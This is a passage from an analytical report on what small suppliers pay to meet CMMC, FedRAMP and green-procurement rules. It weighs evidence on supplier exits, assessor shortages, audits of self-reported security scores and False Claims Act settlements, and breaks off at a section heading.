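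Counting the SBA's whole figure against one three-year period probably overstates the cost, because some equipment lasts longer than a certificate. Suppose about $105,000 of the $593,800 is for the assessment and the other $489,000 buys systems that last six years. The cost for each three-year period would then be about $349,000, and the firm would need $4.4 million in covered revenue instead of $7.4 million. But if the SBA counted only one year of software licenses and monitoring, the firm would need more.

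The figures in the table also hold only if the firm wins the work. With the one-in-four chance of winning used earlier, it would need to bid on about $5.2 million in contracts under the Pentagon's cost estimate and nearly $30 million under the SBA's upper estimate.

### What suppliers say costs the most

During its 2026 review of CMMC, the Pentagon asked companies to name their five "most prohibitive cost drivers" or other burdens, and the security controls that cost the most for the least benefit (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026). The answers help show which of the three cost items matters most, although the questions invited complaints and companies had an interest in lighter rules.

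Federal News Network reported in October on internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's account of that reporting, lists software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about what needs protection as frequent complaints. Some respondents also complained about assessors' fees. Most of these complaints concern meeting the standard or preparing evidence, which fits the Pentagon's view that the assessor's fee is less than half of the cost.

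Individual companies rank these costs differently. In responses the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement collected from its members, a small manufacturer called the outside assessment "the largest cost with the least direct return." That would make sense for a firm that already had most of the safeguards. Another member ranked technology first, including centralized logging and dividing up its network. A healthcare company said medical device makers generally don't support the required encryption, and that replacing the devices would be prohibitively expensive.

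#### Paperwork and conflicting advice

One member said a single safeguard can appear in the security plan, the policies, the configuration records and several other documents. If a software maker renames a setting, the safeguard still works, but someone has to correct every document. The same company wrote that building and running its compliant systems can take up a substantial part of a full-time job, or more. Even a quarter of a full-time job is about 500 hours a year. The Pentagon estimated that a small firm and its IT provider would spend about 310 hours on a whole outside assessment. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the company's includes ongoing monitoring and administration, which the Pentagon left out.

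Consultants and assessors can also disagree about the same system, so a small firm may pay for advice and then pay again when an assessor wants a different product or document. Universities reported a similar problem through their technology association, EDUCAUSE (2026), and said paperwork was diverting resources from security. If they are right, this is the displacement Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Even The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, supports reducing duplicate documentation and inconsistent interpretations.

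#### How much of the company the standard covers

Two firms of the same size can have very different costs because the requirements apply only to systems that handle or protect CUI. Suppose six of a company's 60 employees work with weapons drawings, and a compliant software account costs $1,200 a year. If the company keeps the drawings in an *enclave*, a separate set of systems for sensitive files, it needs six accounts, for a total of $7,200 a year. If it sends the drawings through its ordinary email, it may need all 60 accounts, for a total of $72,000 a year.

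Enclaves only work if sensitive files are sent to them. One of the coalition's members said it had received public information about itself marked as CUI, and that government systems had no reliable way to send files to its protected address. The SBA Office of Advocacy also complained in its *Comment Letter CMMC Program Proposed Rule* (2024) that the rule didn't clearly explain how to create an enclave. Better marking might therefore save suppliers more than a cheaper assessment would.

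### Costs under FedRAMP and green procurement

FedRAMP's cost figures are less precise than CMMC's. In GAO's 2024 audit of the program, agencies and cloud suppliers gave estimates ranging from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because they used different methods. A new supplier can't set a budget from a range that wide, especially since the reported "cost of authorization" may cover rebuilding a product at one company and only documenting it at another.

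FedRAMP has published results on output and waiting time for 20x, its new route, but not on what suppliers spend. 20x could make evidence cheaper to prepare, but suppliers must first build the automated checks, and most still pay an outside assessor. FedRAMP could measure any saving by collecting invoices and staff hours from companies that have used both 20x and the older route.

Defense suppliers that have never applied to FedRAMP also bear some of its cost. A contractor that stores CUI in a cloud service must use one that meets FedRAMP's moderate standard or an equivalent. The small manufacturer quoted above said firms move to government editions because they seem the safest way to pass an assessment, and then pay more for licenses, migration and training. The coalition also worries that the Pentagon won't accept FedRAMP's new Class C in place of the old moderate level, which could prevent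 defense suppliers from using newly certified products.

For green procurement, the best evidence on cost is indirect. In the study by Chiappinelli and colleagues, firms that won green contracts showed no clear change in value added. This gives no sign that compliance was expensive, but green contracts were a tiny share of those firms' revenue.

The CO2 Performance Ladder limits the premium a buyer pays because its price advantage is fixed in advance. With the 4 percent reduction from the earlier example, a certified builder can charge at most 1 / 0.96 times its rival's price, or about 4.2 percent more, and still win. Against a rival bidding €9.8 million, that is a little over €400,000. If certification and any extra work cost less than that, a single contract could pay for them. Actual premiums may be much smaller than this maximum.

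### Who pays in the end

According to CSIS, a defense contractor can recover compliance costs by charging some of them directly to a contract, spreading shared expenses over its contracts as overhead, or adding a share to the price of future bids. Which of these works depends on the contract. Under a *cost-reimbursement* contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable expenses, including a share of overhead. Under a *fixed-price* contract, the contractor gets the agreed price whatever its expenses.

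Suppose a firm spends $105,000 on an outside assessment, and half its work is cost-reimbursement and half is fixed-price. It may be able to charge $52,500 to the government through overhead if it documents the expense and the contract allows it. It has to recover the other $52,500 through higher bids or accept a lower profit. During the rulemaking, companies asked the Pentagon to state that the costs of reassessment and recertification would be reimbursable, but it declined.

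Suppliers can recover compliance costs through higher bids only if their competitors raise theirs too. If every bidder faces the same new cost, prices rise and the government pays most of it. But an established contractor with $20 million of covered work can spread a $105,000 compliance cost across all of it, adding about $10,500 to a $2 million job. A newcomer with no other defense work has to recover the full $105,000 from that job. To match the established firm's price, it must give up about $94,500 in profit, more than half of the $160,000 it would earn at an 8 percent margin.

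The newcomer also pays before it knows whether it will win, and it has no defense contract over which to spread the expense. If it has a one-in-four chance at the $2 million job, its expected profit is $40,000, well below the $105,000 cost of the assessment. With four such jobs to bid on, its expected profit is $160,000, but it still has a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) of winning none and losing the full $105,000. If it also has to build secure systems first, it risks several times as much. A contractor renewing its certificate can lose bids too, but it already has the systems and usually some revenue from current work.

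Public money can cover part of this risk. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon offer grants that can cover CMMC costs. The Pentagon's Project Spectrum gives free cybersecurity advice and helps firms prepare certification documents, and GAO reports that 21,535 companies were taking part in July 2025. CSIS suggests ten-year federal loans for one-time compliance costs. A loan would ease the cash shortage, but a firm that lost every bid would still owe the money unless the government forgave the debt. Buyers using the Ladder often let the winning bidder certify after the award. Doing the same for CMMC would remove most of the newcomer's risk, but the Pentagon would then have to trust an unassessed firm with sensitive information or delay the work.

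## Evidence on whether small suppliers are shut out

The official reason for suspending CMMC's second phase in July 2026 was that the program drives suppliers away. The Department of War said in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that CMMC "is forcing innovative companies out" of the defense industrial base, the roughly 200,000 companies that supply the military. It cited recent data, including reports from the Small Business Administration, but did not say how many firms were affected.

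The best test of this claim would be to count suppliers or bidders before and after the requirement took effect. Surveys of what firms plan to do are weaker evidence, because firms don't always follow through. Testimony is weaker still, because the firms with the most complaints are the most likely to testify, and many would gain if the rule were removed.

### Counts of small defense suppliers

The number of small firms with Pentagon contracts fell by 43 percent between fiscal years 2011 and 2020, according to an October 2021 GAO audit. CMMC can't have caused that fall, because the Pentagon created the program only in 2020 and first put it into contracts in November 2025. The underlying security requirements date from 2016, so they might have contributed to the later part of the decline. But the decline had started by then, and the government rarely checked whether firms complied.

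The department's spending with small businesses rose over the same period, while the number of small firms it bought from fell by 43 percent. The average small contractor therefore received at least 75 percent more in 2020 than in 2011. This suggests that the department was concentrating its purchases among fewer firms, which a security rule wouldn't explain.

The number of small contractors fell by 43 percent over nine years, or about 6 percent a year. Another 6 percent fall in 2026 would only continue that trend. To attribute the decline to CMMC, a researcher would have to show that it had sped up, and that it had sped up most among firms that handle CUI.

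GAO's count also leaves out many of the firms at issue, such as machine shops that work only for a main contractor, because it covers only companies that hold contracts directly. And a firm can drop out of the count without closing or leaving defense work, for example by merging, outgrowing the official definition of a small business or becoming a subcontractor.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the cybersecurity rules. Such a study is now possible because covered calls for bids have specified a CMMC level since November 2025. For similar purchases, such as machined parts, researchers could compare how the number of small bidders changed where the call required Level 2 and where it required only Level 1.

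### Bidders for green contracts in Europe

The evidence from green procurement is more direct because European buyers publish how many bids they receive. Ricour's master's thesis, *Evaluating the Impact of Environmental Award Criteria in EU Construction Public Procurement* (2025), uses notices for large construction contracts from 2012 to 2023. It measures how each public buyer's results changed after the EU's 2014 procurement directive, and compares buyers that used environmental award criteria after the directive with buyers that did not.

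Buyers that adopted green criteria received 15.1 to 23.7 percent fewer bids than they otherwise would have, depending on the version of the analysis. A buyer that would have received six bids would get about five. The drop was statistically significant and surprisingly large for award criteria, which don't exclude anyone. Some firms may have expected to lose, or decided that the extra paperwork wasn't worth it. A purchase condition would presumably deter more firms.

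The green criteria may not be the cause of this result, because buyers chose whether to use them and may have changed other things at the same time. Ricour found that the estimated value of contracts also rose, by 14.6 to 17.5 percent among buyers that met a stricter definition of adoption. Ricour treats this as a rise in project costs, but it could also mean that these buyers were offering bigger or more complex jobs, which fewer builders can take on regardless of the criteria.

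The thesis also doesn't show which firms stopped bidding. Its data cover only contracts above the EU's threshold for building works, around €5 million, and many small builders work on projects of that size only as subcontractors. The thesis compares just two periods, so it can't show whether bidders came back once they were used to the criteria.

Swedish research by Lundberg and colleagues found a weaker response. Ricour summarizes their 2015 and 2018 papers as showing that green procurement, as buyers currently design it, has had only a small impact on supplier participation. This is good for small firms' access to contracts but less good for the environment, because lax criteria give few firms a reason to change. Both sets of results can be right, since green criteria are stricter in some countries and industries than in others.

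### What defense suppliers say about leaving

The most recent survey of defense suppliers' plans shows no sign of a mass exit. It was conducted after the pause by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments. Most respondents were still working toward Level 2 certification or already had it, and cybersecurity spending was largely unchanged, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. But a firm that had given up on defense work would have had little reason to respond, so the survey is better evidence about the firms that stayed than about how many left.

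*Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause. A firm can support a pause without planning to leave the defense market. The sample is also small and self-selected. The 509 defense industry responses that Hive Systems describes would represent about a quarter of 1 percent of the industrial base if each came from a different company, although some came from associations with many members.

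Small and mid-sized aerospace and defense companies told Reuters in 2026 that high costs and long waits for outside assessments were prompting them to reconsider defense work (The Star, *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*, 2026). These are specific complaints from the kind of firms said to be shut out, but they show that firms were considering leaving, not that any had left.

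The government's evidence looks similar. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that the SBA told the Pentagon CMMC was "the number one topic" in conversations its administrator, Kelly Loeffler, had while touring small and medium-sized businesses. That shows the program worries small firms, which few people dispute. The same article mentions GAO's March 2026 audit as a warning about firms being forced out. GAO did write that small businesses "may decide not to participate" because of the cost, but it listed this among the risks the Pentagon had not assessed and did not count how many firms had left.

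The timing also casts some doubt on the Pentagon's claim. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in July that costs, complex timelines and too few assessors were together "actively forcing" small businesses and new entrants to opt out, MeriTalk reported. But outside assessments were not due to become a general requirement until November. Any firms that had already left because of them must have acted in anticipation or had a customer that asked for an assessment early. CSIS reports that some Pentagon program offices did begin putting Level 2 assessments in their calls for bids in 2026.

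#### MITRE's study of barriers to entry

The largest recent study of security rules and defense suppliers is MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025). MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, collected data from 105 organizations through interviews, focus groups and questionnaires between July and November 2025. It classed 28 of them as small businesses. MITRE describes the findings as based on the experiences of 6,734 companies, a figure that adds the 6,629 companies that the participating industry groups and security providers represent.

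Most of the barriers participants described come from the rules for classified contracts, which are separate from CMMC. A company needs a government customer to sponsor it for clearance, and agencies are often unwilling to do so or don't know how. FedRAMP has a similar bottleneck. Reviews of companies with foreign owners commonly take 40 weeks or more. MITRE concludes that small and nontraditional suppliers find the security requirements fragmented and costly, and that this deters them from entering the market and leaves the Pentagon more dependent on large contractors.

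The study records barriers as participants experienced them. It doesn't estimate how many firms stayed away, and it doesn't separate CMMC from the rest of the security system. Nearly all of its data predate November 10, 2025, when CMMC first appeared in contracts. MITRE traced most of the problems to how officials interpret and apply the rules, and few to the law or basic policy. If that is also true of CMMC, the government could remove some barriers without weakening the standard.

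### Barriers other than the price of compliance

A small firm can lose government work even if it can afford the certificate the work requires. A customer may ask for a higher level than necessary, no assessor may be available in time, or an established competitor may have had a head start.

#### Main contractors that ask for too much

The Pentagon expected most small businesses to need only CMMC Level 1 because they generally don't handle controlled unclassified information. But some prime contractors demand Level 2 as a precaution, which CSIS compares to an insurance policy.

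When a main contractor requires Level 2 as a precaution, the subcontractor pays most of the cost. Suppose a main contractor sees a 5 percent chance that it will need to share CUI with a bracket supplier, and that finding a certified replacement halfway through the job would cost $200,000. Requiring Level 2 from the start saves the main contractor $10,000 on average, but the supplier might have to spend $100,000 or more to comply. If the supplier could add that full amount to its price, the main contractor would probably settle for Level 1. But a small firm with several competitors often can't raise its price, so the main contractor has little reason to check whether the requirement is necessary.

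The government can make this worse by marking too much information as CUI. One member of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained of "CUI creep," in which program managers label ordinary text or data about commercial products as sensitive. Another member, a healthcare company, warned that extending Level 2 requirements to specialized medical suppliers, many of them small, could disrupt its supply chain.

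Nobody has published a count of subcontractors that face Level 2 requirements without handling CUI, so the size of the problem is unknown. It may persist despite the Pentagon's suspension, which doesn't stop main contractors from demanding certificates. Such demands could be one reason most firms in Redspin's survey were still pursuing certification.

#### Too few assessors

As of December 2025, The Cyber AB had authorized 92 assessment firms, according to GAO, and another 28 were waiting for authorization or for the government to inspect their systems. Those firms could draw on 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom were qualified to lead a team.

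Davies contrasted these numbers with the more than 100,000 companies that she said would need an outside assessment. DefenseScoop put the number of approved assessors at around 100, but that is roughly the number of assessment firms, which had about seven certified assessors each on average. The gap is smaller than a thousand to one, though still large. If each assessor spent 1,500 hours a year on assessments, and each assessment took the 120 hours that the Pentagon estimates for a small company, the yearly capacity would be

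633 × 1,500 / 120 ≈ 7,900 assessments

A certificate lasts three years, so 100,000 companies would need about 33,000 assessments a year, more than four times that capacity. Certified professionals, who have less training, may join a team under an assessor's supervision. If one of them filled a place on each three-person team, capacity would rise to about 11,900 assessments a year. Meeting demand would then require about 1,800 certified assessors, compared with about 2,700 if assessors filled every place. These figures fit the view of experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) that the Pentagon needs thousands of assessors.

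The shortage would have developed gradually, because the requirement applied only to new contracts at first. But any firm still in the queue when a contract came up for award would have been ineligible, even if its security was excellent. A large contractor could rely on its other work while it waited, but a small firm whose only defense contract was up for renewal could lose all its defense revenue because of a delay of a few months.

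The Pentagon planned to handle shortages of assessors with waivers. A January 2025 memo allowed senior officials to waive the assessment requirement for particular purchases. GAO warned that waivers would not increase the number of assessors and, if officials used them often, could defeat the program's purpose. The memo advised against waivers for work that must go to contractors cleared for classified information, so subcontractors on those jobs would still need certificates even if they couldn't find an assessor.

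#### The head start of established suppliers

CSIS warns that established contractors can spread the cost of compliance over existing work, which gives them an advantage over companies bidding for their first award.

If this is the main effect, CMMC would keep new firms out more than it would push existing ones to leave. A count of departures would then understate the harm, because it would miss firms that never entered. A better measure would be the share of contracts going to companies that had not worked for the Pentagon in, say, the previous five years. If that share held steady for contracts that required Level 2, it would be evidence against the head-start argument.

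### Help for small suppliers

Roughly three-quarters of defense suppliers are small, which means about 150,000 companies. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) offer them several kinds of help. These figures from GAO date from July and August 2025:

| Program | What it offers | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Project Spectrum | Free advice, training and help with certification documents | 21,535 |
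| NSA Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | Free threat information, scans for weaknesses and blocking of malicious sites | About 1,600 |
| Valion Cloud | Pilot of a shared secure cloud for small firms | 75 |
| Army enclave marketplace | Pilot of a market for secure work environments | Not open to the public |
| Mentor-Protégé Program | Guidance from an experienced contractor | 65 pairs |

The programs that offer the most help reach the fewest firms. A shared cloud could spare a small company much of the work of building secure systems, but Valion Cloud, which provides one, had only 75 participants. Project Spectrum is far larger, but GAO calls its participants companies in one place and registered users in another, and some of those users may have done little more than sign up. The NSA's free services cover only part of some CMMC requirements.

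Industry representatives told GAO that the resources were generally helpful. But none of the figures show whether participants later earned a certificate or won a contract, and firms that seek help may already be more determined than others. If more companies apply for Valion Cloud than it can take, the Pentagon could choose among them by lottery, then compare how many selected and unselected applicants were still bidding for defense work two years later.

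Shared platforms have a somewhat better record in the cloud program, where Vannevar obtained its own authorization by using Knox's authorized platform. One success doesn't show how much such a platform saves. A defense supplier that rents one still has to train its staff and keep sensitive files out of its ordinary email.

State grants directly reduce suppliers' costs. CSIS recommends expanding them but doesn't report their results. A grant can't get a firm an earlier assessment date, though, and if assessors remain scarce, some of the money could go toward higher assessment fees.

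Tiered levels are supposed to protect small firms by matching the requirement to the risk. CMMC already has them, but they work only if customers ask for the right level. Better marking of CUI would help customers do that and would also shorten the queue for assessors. If a third of the 100,000 companies did not need Level 2, yearly demand would fall from about 33,000 assessments to 22,000, which is still about twice what the assessors available in late 2025 could handle, even with supervised help.

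The Pentagon's reform task force has considered changes of this kind. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, they include clearer CUI marking, more consistent guidance for assessors and credit for work firms have already done under other security standards. The department had not approved any of these steps by the end of October.

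Letting suppliers prove compliance after they win a contract would help newcomers most, and buyers using the CO2 Performance Ladder already allow it. However, no study has measured whether this brings in more small bidders. The nearest evidence comes from FedRAMP's first 20x pilot, which removed the need for a sponsor and quickly drew applicants, but FedRAMP did not report how many of them were small.

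## Inspections compared with what suppliers reported

Spending on compliance improves security only if suppliers do what they report. Defense contracting allows an unusually direct check, because companies score themselves on the same scale that inspectors use.

### How the self-assessment score works

A contractor that meets all 110 requirements for controlled unclassified information (CUI) scores 110. It subtracts 1, 3 or 5 points for each requirement it doesn't meet, with larger deductions for more serious gaps. The deductions can total 313, so the lowest possible score is −203. A company that failed 22 five-point requirements would score zero even if it met the other 88. According to the law firm Sidley (2026), contract clauses require the company to enter its score in the Supplier Performance Risk System and allow the government to review its safeguards.

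Suppose a machine shop scores itself, and an inspector then scores the same computers:

| Safeguard | Points at stake | What the shop reports | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second login factor | 5 | Met: it bought the software | Not met: nobody switched it on |
| Control of USB drives | 5 | Met: a written policy bans them | Not met: the computers accept any drive |
| Scans for known weaknesses | 5 | Met: it ran one when it installed the network | Not met: no scan in two years |
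| Closing unused accounts | 1 | Met: a manager keeps track | Not met: two former employees can still log in |
| Encryption of stored drawings | 1 | Not met | Not met |
| The other 105 requirements | – | Met | Met |
| **Score** | | **109** | **93** |

The shop counted a purchase, a written rule and an old scan as working safeguards. It didn't make anything up, but this is one way paper compliance arises. Even with the inspector's score of 93, anyone who stole an employee's password could log in and copy the drawings. The score reflects which safeguards are missing and doesn't measure whether the remaining ones would stop an intruder.

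### What the Pentagon's auditors found

The Pentagon's Inspector General audited contractors' systems at least three times between 2018 and 2022. In 2018, it reported that seven missile defense contractors did not consistently protect technical information on their unclassified networks. The two later audits were not limited to missile defense. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) started with 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had defense contracts worth $1 million or more. It excluded 17 because the contract had expired, the company had no controlled unclassified information, or the company kept that information on government systems. It found deficiencies at all nine remaining contractors, including weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and known weaknesses that the contractors had not fixed.

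The 2022 audit covered universities and companies that do military research. For the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), auditors started with 15 of 15,187 contracts and ended up assessing ten contractors. All ten fell short on something:

| Weakness | Contractors, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| No automated control of removable media | 5 |
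| No enforced multifactor authentication or strong passwords | 4 |
| Unused accounts left open | 4 |
| Slow to find or deal with known weaknesses | 3 |
| Unencrypted workstations | 2 |
| Missing physical security controls | 2 |
| No monitoring of network traffic or adequate virus scanning | 1 |
| No incident response plan | 1 |

The 100 percent failure rate makes the results in the table sound worse than they are. If the auditors checked all eight areas at every contractor, they made 80 checks and found weaknesses in 22 of them, or about 28 percent. When a standard has many parts, even a company that meets most of them can easily have at least one weakness. A company with a 98 percent chance of meeting each of the 110 requirements, independently of the others, would have only an 11 percent chance (0.98¹¹⁰) of meeting them all.

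But some of the gaps were serious. One contractor had not fixed a flaw even though a solution had been available since 2017. Another had switched off its firewall's alerts because the system had few users and the administrator trusted them. The same contractor couldn't schedule weekly full virus scans because it shut its computers down after hours to save money.

Some findings involved disagreements about what the standard requires, so two careful inspectors could give the same company somewhat different scores. A Pentagon research official argued that a contractor could protect stored files by means other than encryption, such as secure offline storage. The auditors replied that the contractor's locked doors wouldn't stop an insider from taking a hard drive. In the 2019 audit, they wanted the Pentagon to require passwords of at least 15 characters, but its chief information office said federal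 rules on CUI prohibited this. The DoD Office of Inspector General still lists a related recommendation to that office as open.

#### Changes that followed the inspections

The audits also contain some of the most direct evidence that checking changes what suppliers do. The contractor whose firewall was not sending alerts turned them on, began daily full virus scans and corrected a login setting, all during or after the auditors' virtual visit. Another started disabling unused accounts automatically, and a third said it had blocked USB drives in response to the draft report. All three already had a contractual duty to protect the information, but they made these changes only after the auditors began checking.

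However, the auditors confirmed some of the fixes from screenshots, and a company can change a setting back later. They also had no comparison group, but it is easier to attribute a fix to an auditor's question when it comes within weeks than to attribute a slow fall in emissions to a green contract.

Apart from such audits, almost nobody had checked contractors' security. In 2019, the auditors reported that contracting offices had no process for verifying it and didn't always know which contractors held CUI. Under a rule that took effect on November 30, 2020, contracting officers had to verify compliance, but only for new contracts and extensions. When the auditors recommended checking older contracts too, the Pentagon's contracting policy director objected to the administrative and financial burden.

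#### One contractor's two scores

The 2019 and 2022 audits found that contractors fell short of what they had agreed to do. Because the contracts predated the scoring rule, neither audit compared its findings with a reported score, so the audits don't measure how much contractors overstated their compliance.

Better evidence comes from the Defense Contract Management Agency, which houses the Pentagon's own assessment center, DIBCAC. In October 2021, an Alabama company called LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score of 110. The agency assessed the company in February 2024 and gave it a score of −170, according to Sidley, deducting 280 of a possible 313 points.

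It seems unlikely that a company had all 110 safeguards in place and then lost nearly all of them, though some may have lapsed between the two scores, which are more than two years apart. This is a single case, and it is public because it ended in a fraud settlement, so it can't show how often contractors inflate their scores.

### Higher scores, less confidence

CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defense contractors, commissioned a survey of 302 of them in May 2026 and published it that August. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that their average self-reported score was +51, up from +33 the year before. But only 65 percent were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 89 percent in 2025 and 94 percent in 2024.

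The higher scores may reflect real improvements. Respondents also reported adopting more security tools, and their average compliance budget had risen sharply, to $155,204 a year. But self-assessments had become a condition of new contracts in November 2025, which gave companies more reason to score themselves generously. If the scores were inflated, that would explain why fewer respondents trusted them.

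A more innocent explanation for the fall in confidence is that companies preparing for an outside assessment learn how much evidence an assessor will want, and may realize that their old scores were guesses. Their confidence would then fall even as their security improved. The survey can't separate these explanations, because nobody inspected the respondents.

An average of +51 also means that a typical respondent admitted to missing many safeguards. The 59 lost points could be about a dozen five-point safeguards or dozens of smaller ones. So contractors don't all claim full compliance when surveyed, though the scores they entered in the government database could be different.

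CyberSheath benefits when contractors doubt themselves, and its chief executive used the results to argue that verification should remain central to CMMC. But not every result helped its sales pitch, since just over half the respondents said their budgets were about right and another 24 percent said they had more than enough.

Kiteworks, which sells software for sharing sensitive files, released its own survey the same week. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, found the two surveys broadly consistent. A company can feel more secure and still doubt the number it reported, so the rising confidence in the headline need not contradict CyberSheath's falling figure.

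### How a false score becomes fraud

The main penalty for a false report comes from the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law that prohibits false requests for government payment. If a contractor agrees to meet the 110 requirements and then invoices the government knowing that it hasn't met them, the invoice can be a false claim, even if the parts it delivered were perfect.

An honest mistake isn't fraud, but "knowing" under the law includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to check whether its claims are true. A reported score helps prosecutors because it records what the company claimed on a given date. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that a low score from a government assessment can then serve as documentary evidence that the company's claims for payment were knowingly false.

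The Justice Department has used the law this way since 2022. These are four of the settlements:

| Company | Announced | Score claimed | Score found | Payment | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | 104 | −142 | $4.6 million | Its head of security |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | 110 | −170 | $507,144 | Government assessors |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | – | – | $2.04 million | A former employee |
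| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | – | – | $13 million | A former cybersecurity director |

The MORSECORP case has the fullest public record, because the company admitted the facts. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. Until that month, it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. According to The Record, the consultant had found the company failing 78 percent of the standard, which is about 86 of the 110 requirements.

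MORSECORP corrected its score in June 2023, eleven months after it heard from the consultant and three months after it received a subpoena. Its head of security had sued under the Act's whistleblower provisions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The delay shows a problem with voluntary checks. Hiring the consultant was responsible, but once the company had the result, it could no longer say it didn't know its score was wrong.

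LOGZONE did not admit liability, and the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* describes the claims against it as allegations only. LOGZONE allegedly overstated its score by more than MORSECORP did but paid about a ninth as much, so the size of the gap alone doesn't determine the payment.

The two most recent cases concern missing safeguards rather than a disputed score. The Justice Department alleges in *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) that one of Honeywell's networks didn't meet the standard between April 2020 and December 2023. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, reports allegations that ILC Dover stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards and lacked security plans for some of its systems. Ingersoll Rand, which bought ILC Dover in June 2024, says it learned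 of the problem after the purchase and brought the company into compliance by that October. It admitted no liability.

If Ingersoll Rand's account is right, the new owner took about four months to fix problems that had allegedly lasted six years. The old owner could presumably have done the same if it had expected anyone to check.

Small suppliers have paid settlements too. In December 2025, Swiss Automation, a precision machining company, settled for about $420,000, according to Arnold & Porter's *NIST SP Standards Strike Again* (2025). The government alleged that the company hadn't adequately protected technical drawings of parts it made for other contractors. Swiss Automation supplied those contractors rather than the Pentagon, so the law can apply to a company that received the requirement through flow-down.

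#### Whether the threat is large enough

The risk of a settlement deters false reporting only if a company thinks it might get caught. Suppose a contractor would save $250,000 by skipping the safeguards. If a false report could cost it $507,144, as in the LOGZONE case, it would come out ahead financially, on average, by lying whenever the chance of getting caught was below 49 percent. With a potential cost of $4.6 million, that threshold falls to about 5 percent.

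This leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and the cost of eventually installing the safeguards, so the real thresholds are lower. Even so, a small contractor with small contracts may face too little risk to change its behavior. Public settlements have been few compared with the roughly 200,000 companies in the defense industrial base, and the government did not routinely inspect most of them.

Insiders make it more likely that a supplier's false report will be discovered. The whistleblowers in the MORSECORP, Honeywell and ILC cases each received about 18 percent of the settlement, which came to $2.35 million for the former ILC director. A head of security knows which safeguards are missing and can gain a great deal by reporting it. A 20-person machine shop that outsources its IT support may have no such employee, so this kind of enforcement probably works best at larger companies. Inspections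 can lead to a case even when no insider comes forward. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* says the LOGZONE case began with a government assessment and had no whistleblower.

### Why the failure rate is still unknown

None of this evidence comes from a random sample of companies. The Inspector General's auditors used their judgment to choose samples, aiming for a range of contractors. Whistleblowers sue when they have seen something wrong, and the Justice Department settles the cases it thinks it could win.

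Public cases can greatly overstate how common badly inflated scores are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contractors have such scores, and insiders and inspectors expose five of them, along with one of the other 900 for something minor. Five of the six public cases would then involve badly inflated scores, although only one in ten contractors had such a score.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) combines audit findings with what the office learned while helping fraud investigators. Its list of weaknesses is therefore a good guide to what goes wrong at companies under investigation, but it doesn't show how common those weaknesses are elsewhere.

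The audits are less skewed than the lawsuits, because the auditors weren't following up accusations. All 19 contractors in the 2019 and 2022 audits had some weakness. If the auditors had drawn them at random from a single group, we could be 95 percent confident that at least 85 percent of that group had some weakness. They didn't draw at random, and the two audits covered different groups, so that figure is only a rough indication. It also counts contractors with any weakness at all, so it doesn't indicate how many would score −142.

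The bias can also run the other way. A company where nobody can recognize a bad score won't have a whistleblower, so the worst cases may never become public.

Inspecting a random sample of companies would settle much of this, and it wouldn't be very expensive. If the Pentagon drew 200 companies at random from its score database and sent inspectors to each, it could estimate the share of inflated scores to within about 7 percentage points. At the 120 hours the Pentagon allows for assessing a small company, the inspections would take 24,000 hours, or a year for 16 assessors. The experiment in Gujarat used repeat measurements of this kind to find out how often auditors distorted their reports.

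### When outside assessment fails

Because self-assessments were unreliable, the Defense Department planned to have accredited firms assess suppliers under CMMC. FedRAMP has used such firms for years, and its experience with Microsoft shows how these assessments can fail.

ProPublica reported in 2026 that FedRAMP had authorized GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 cloud software for sensitive government data, on December 26, 2024. Shortly before, FedRAMP's reviewers had written that there was "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." They had managed to examine only two of GCC High's many services, email and Teams, and had found problems in how Microsoft scanned for weaknesses and fixed them.

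The review had begun in April 2020, after an outside assessor and the Justice Department had both approved the product. FedRAMP asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely provided such detail but Microsoft never did. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the talks in October 2023 and told Microsoft it would have to start over. A new director reopened the review the following summer.

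Microsoft disputes much of this. It says it provided comprehensive documentation, that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, and that it never received the reviewers' final criticism. It also says its products meet federal requirements.

#### Assessors who couldn't see enough

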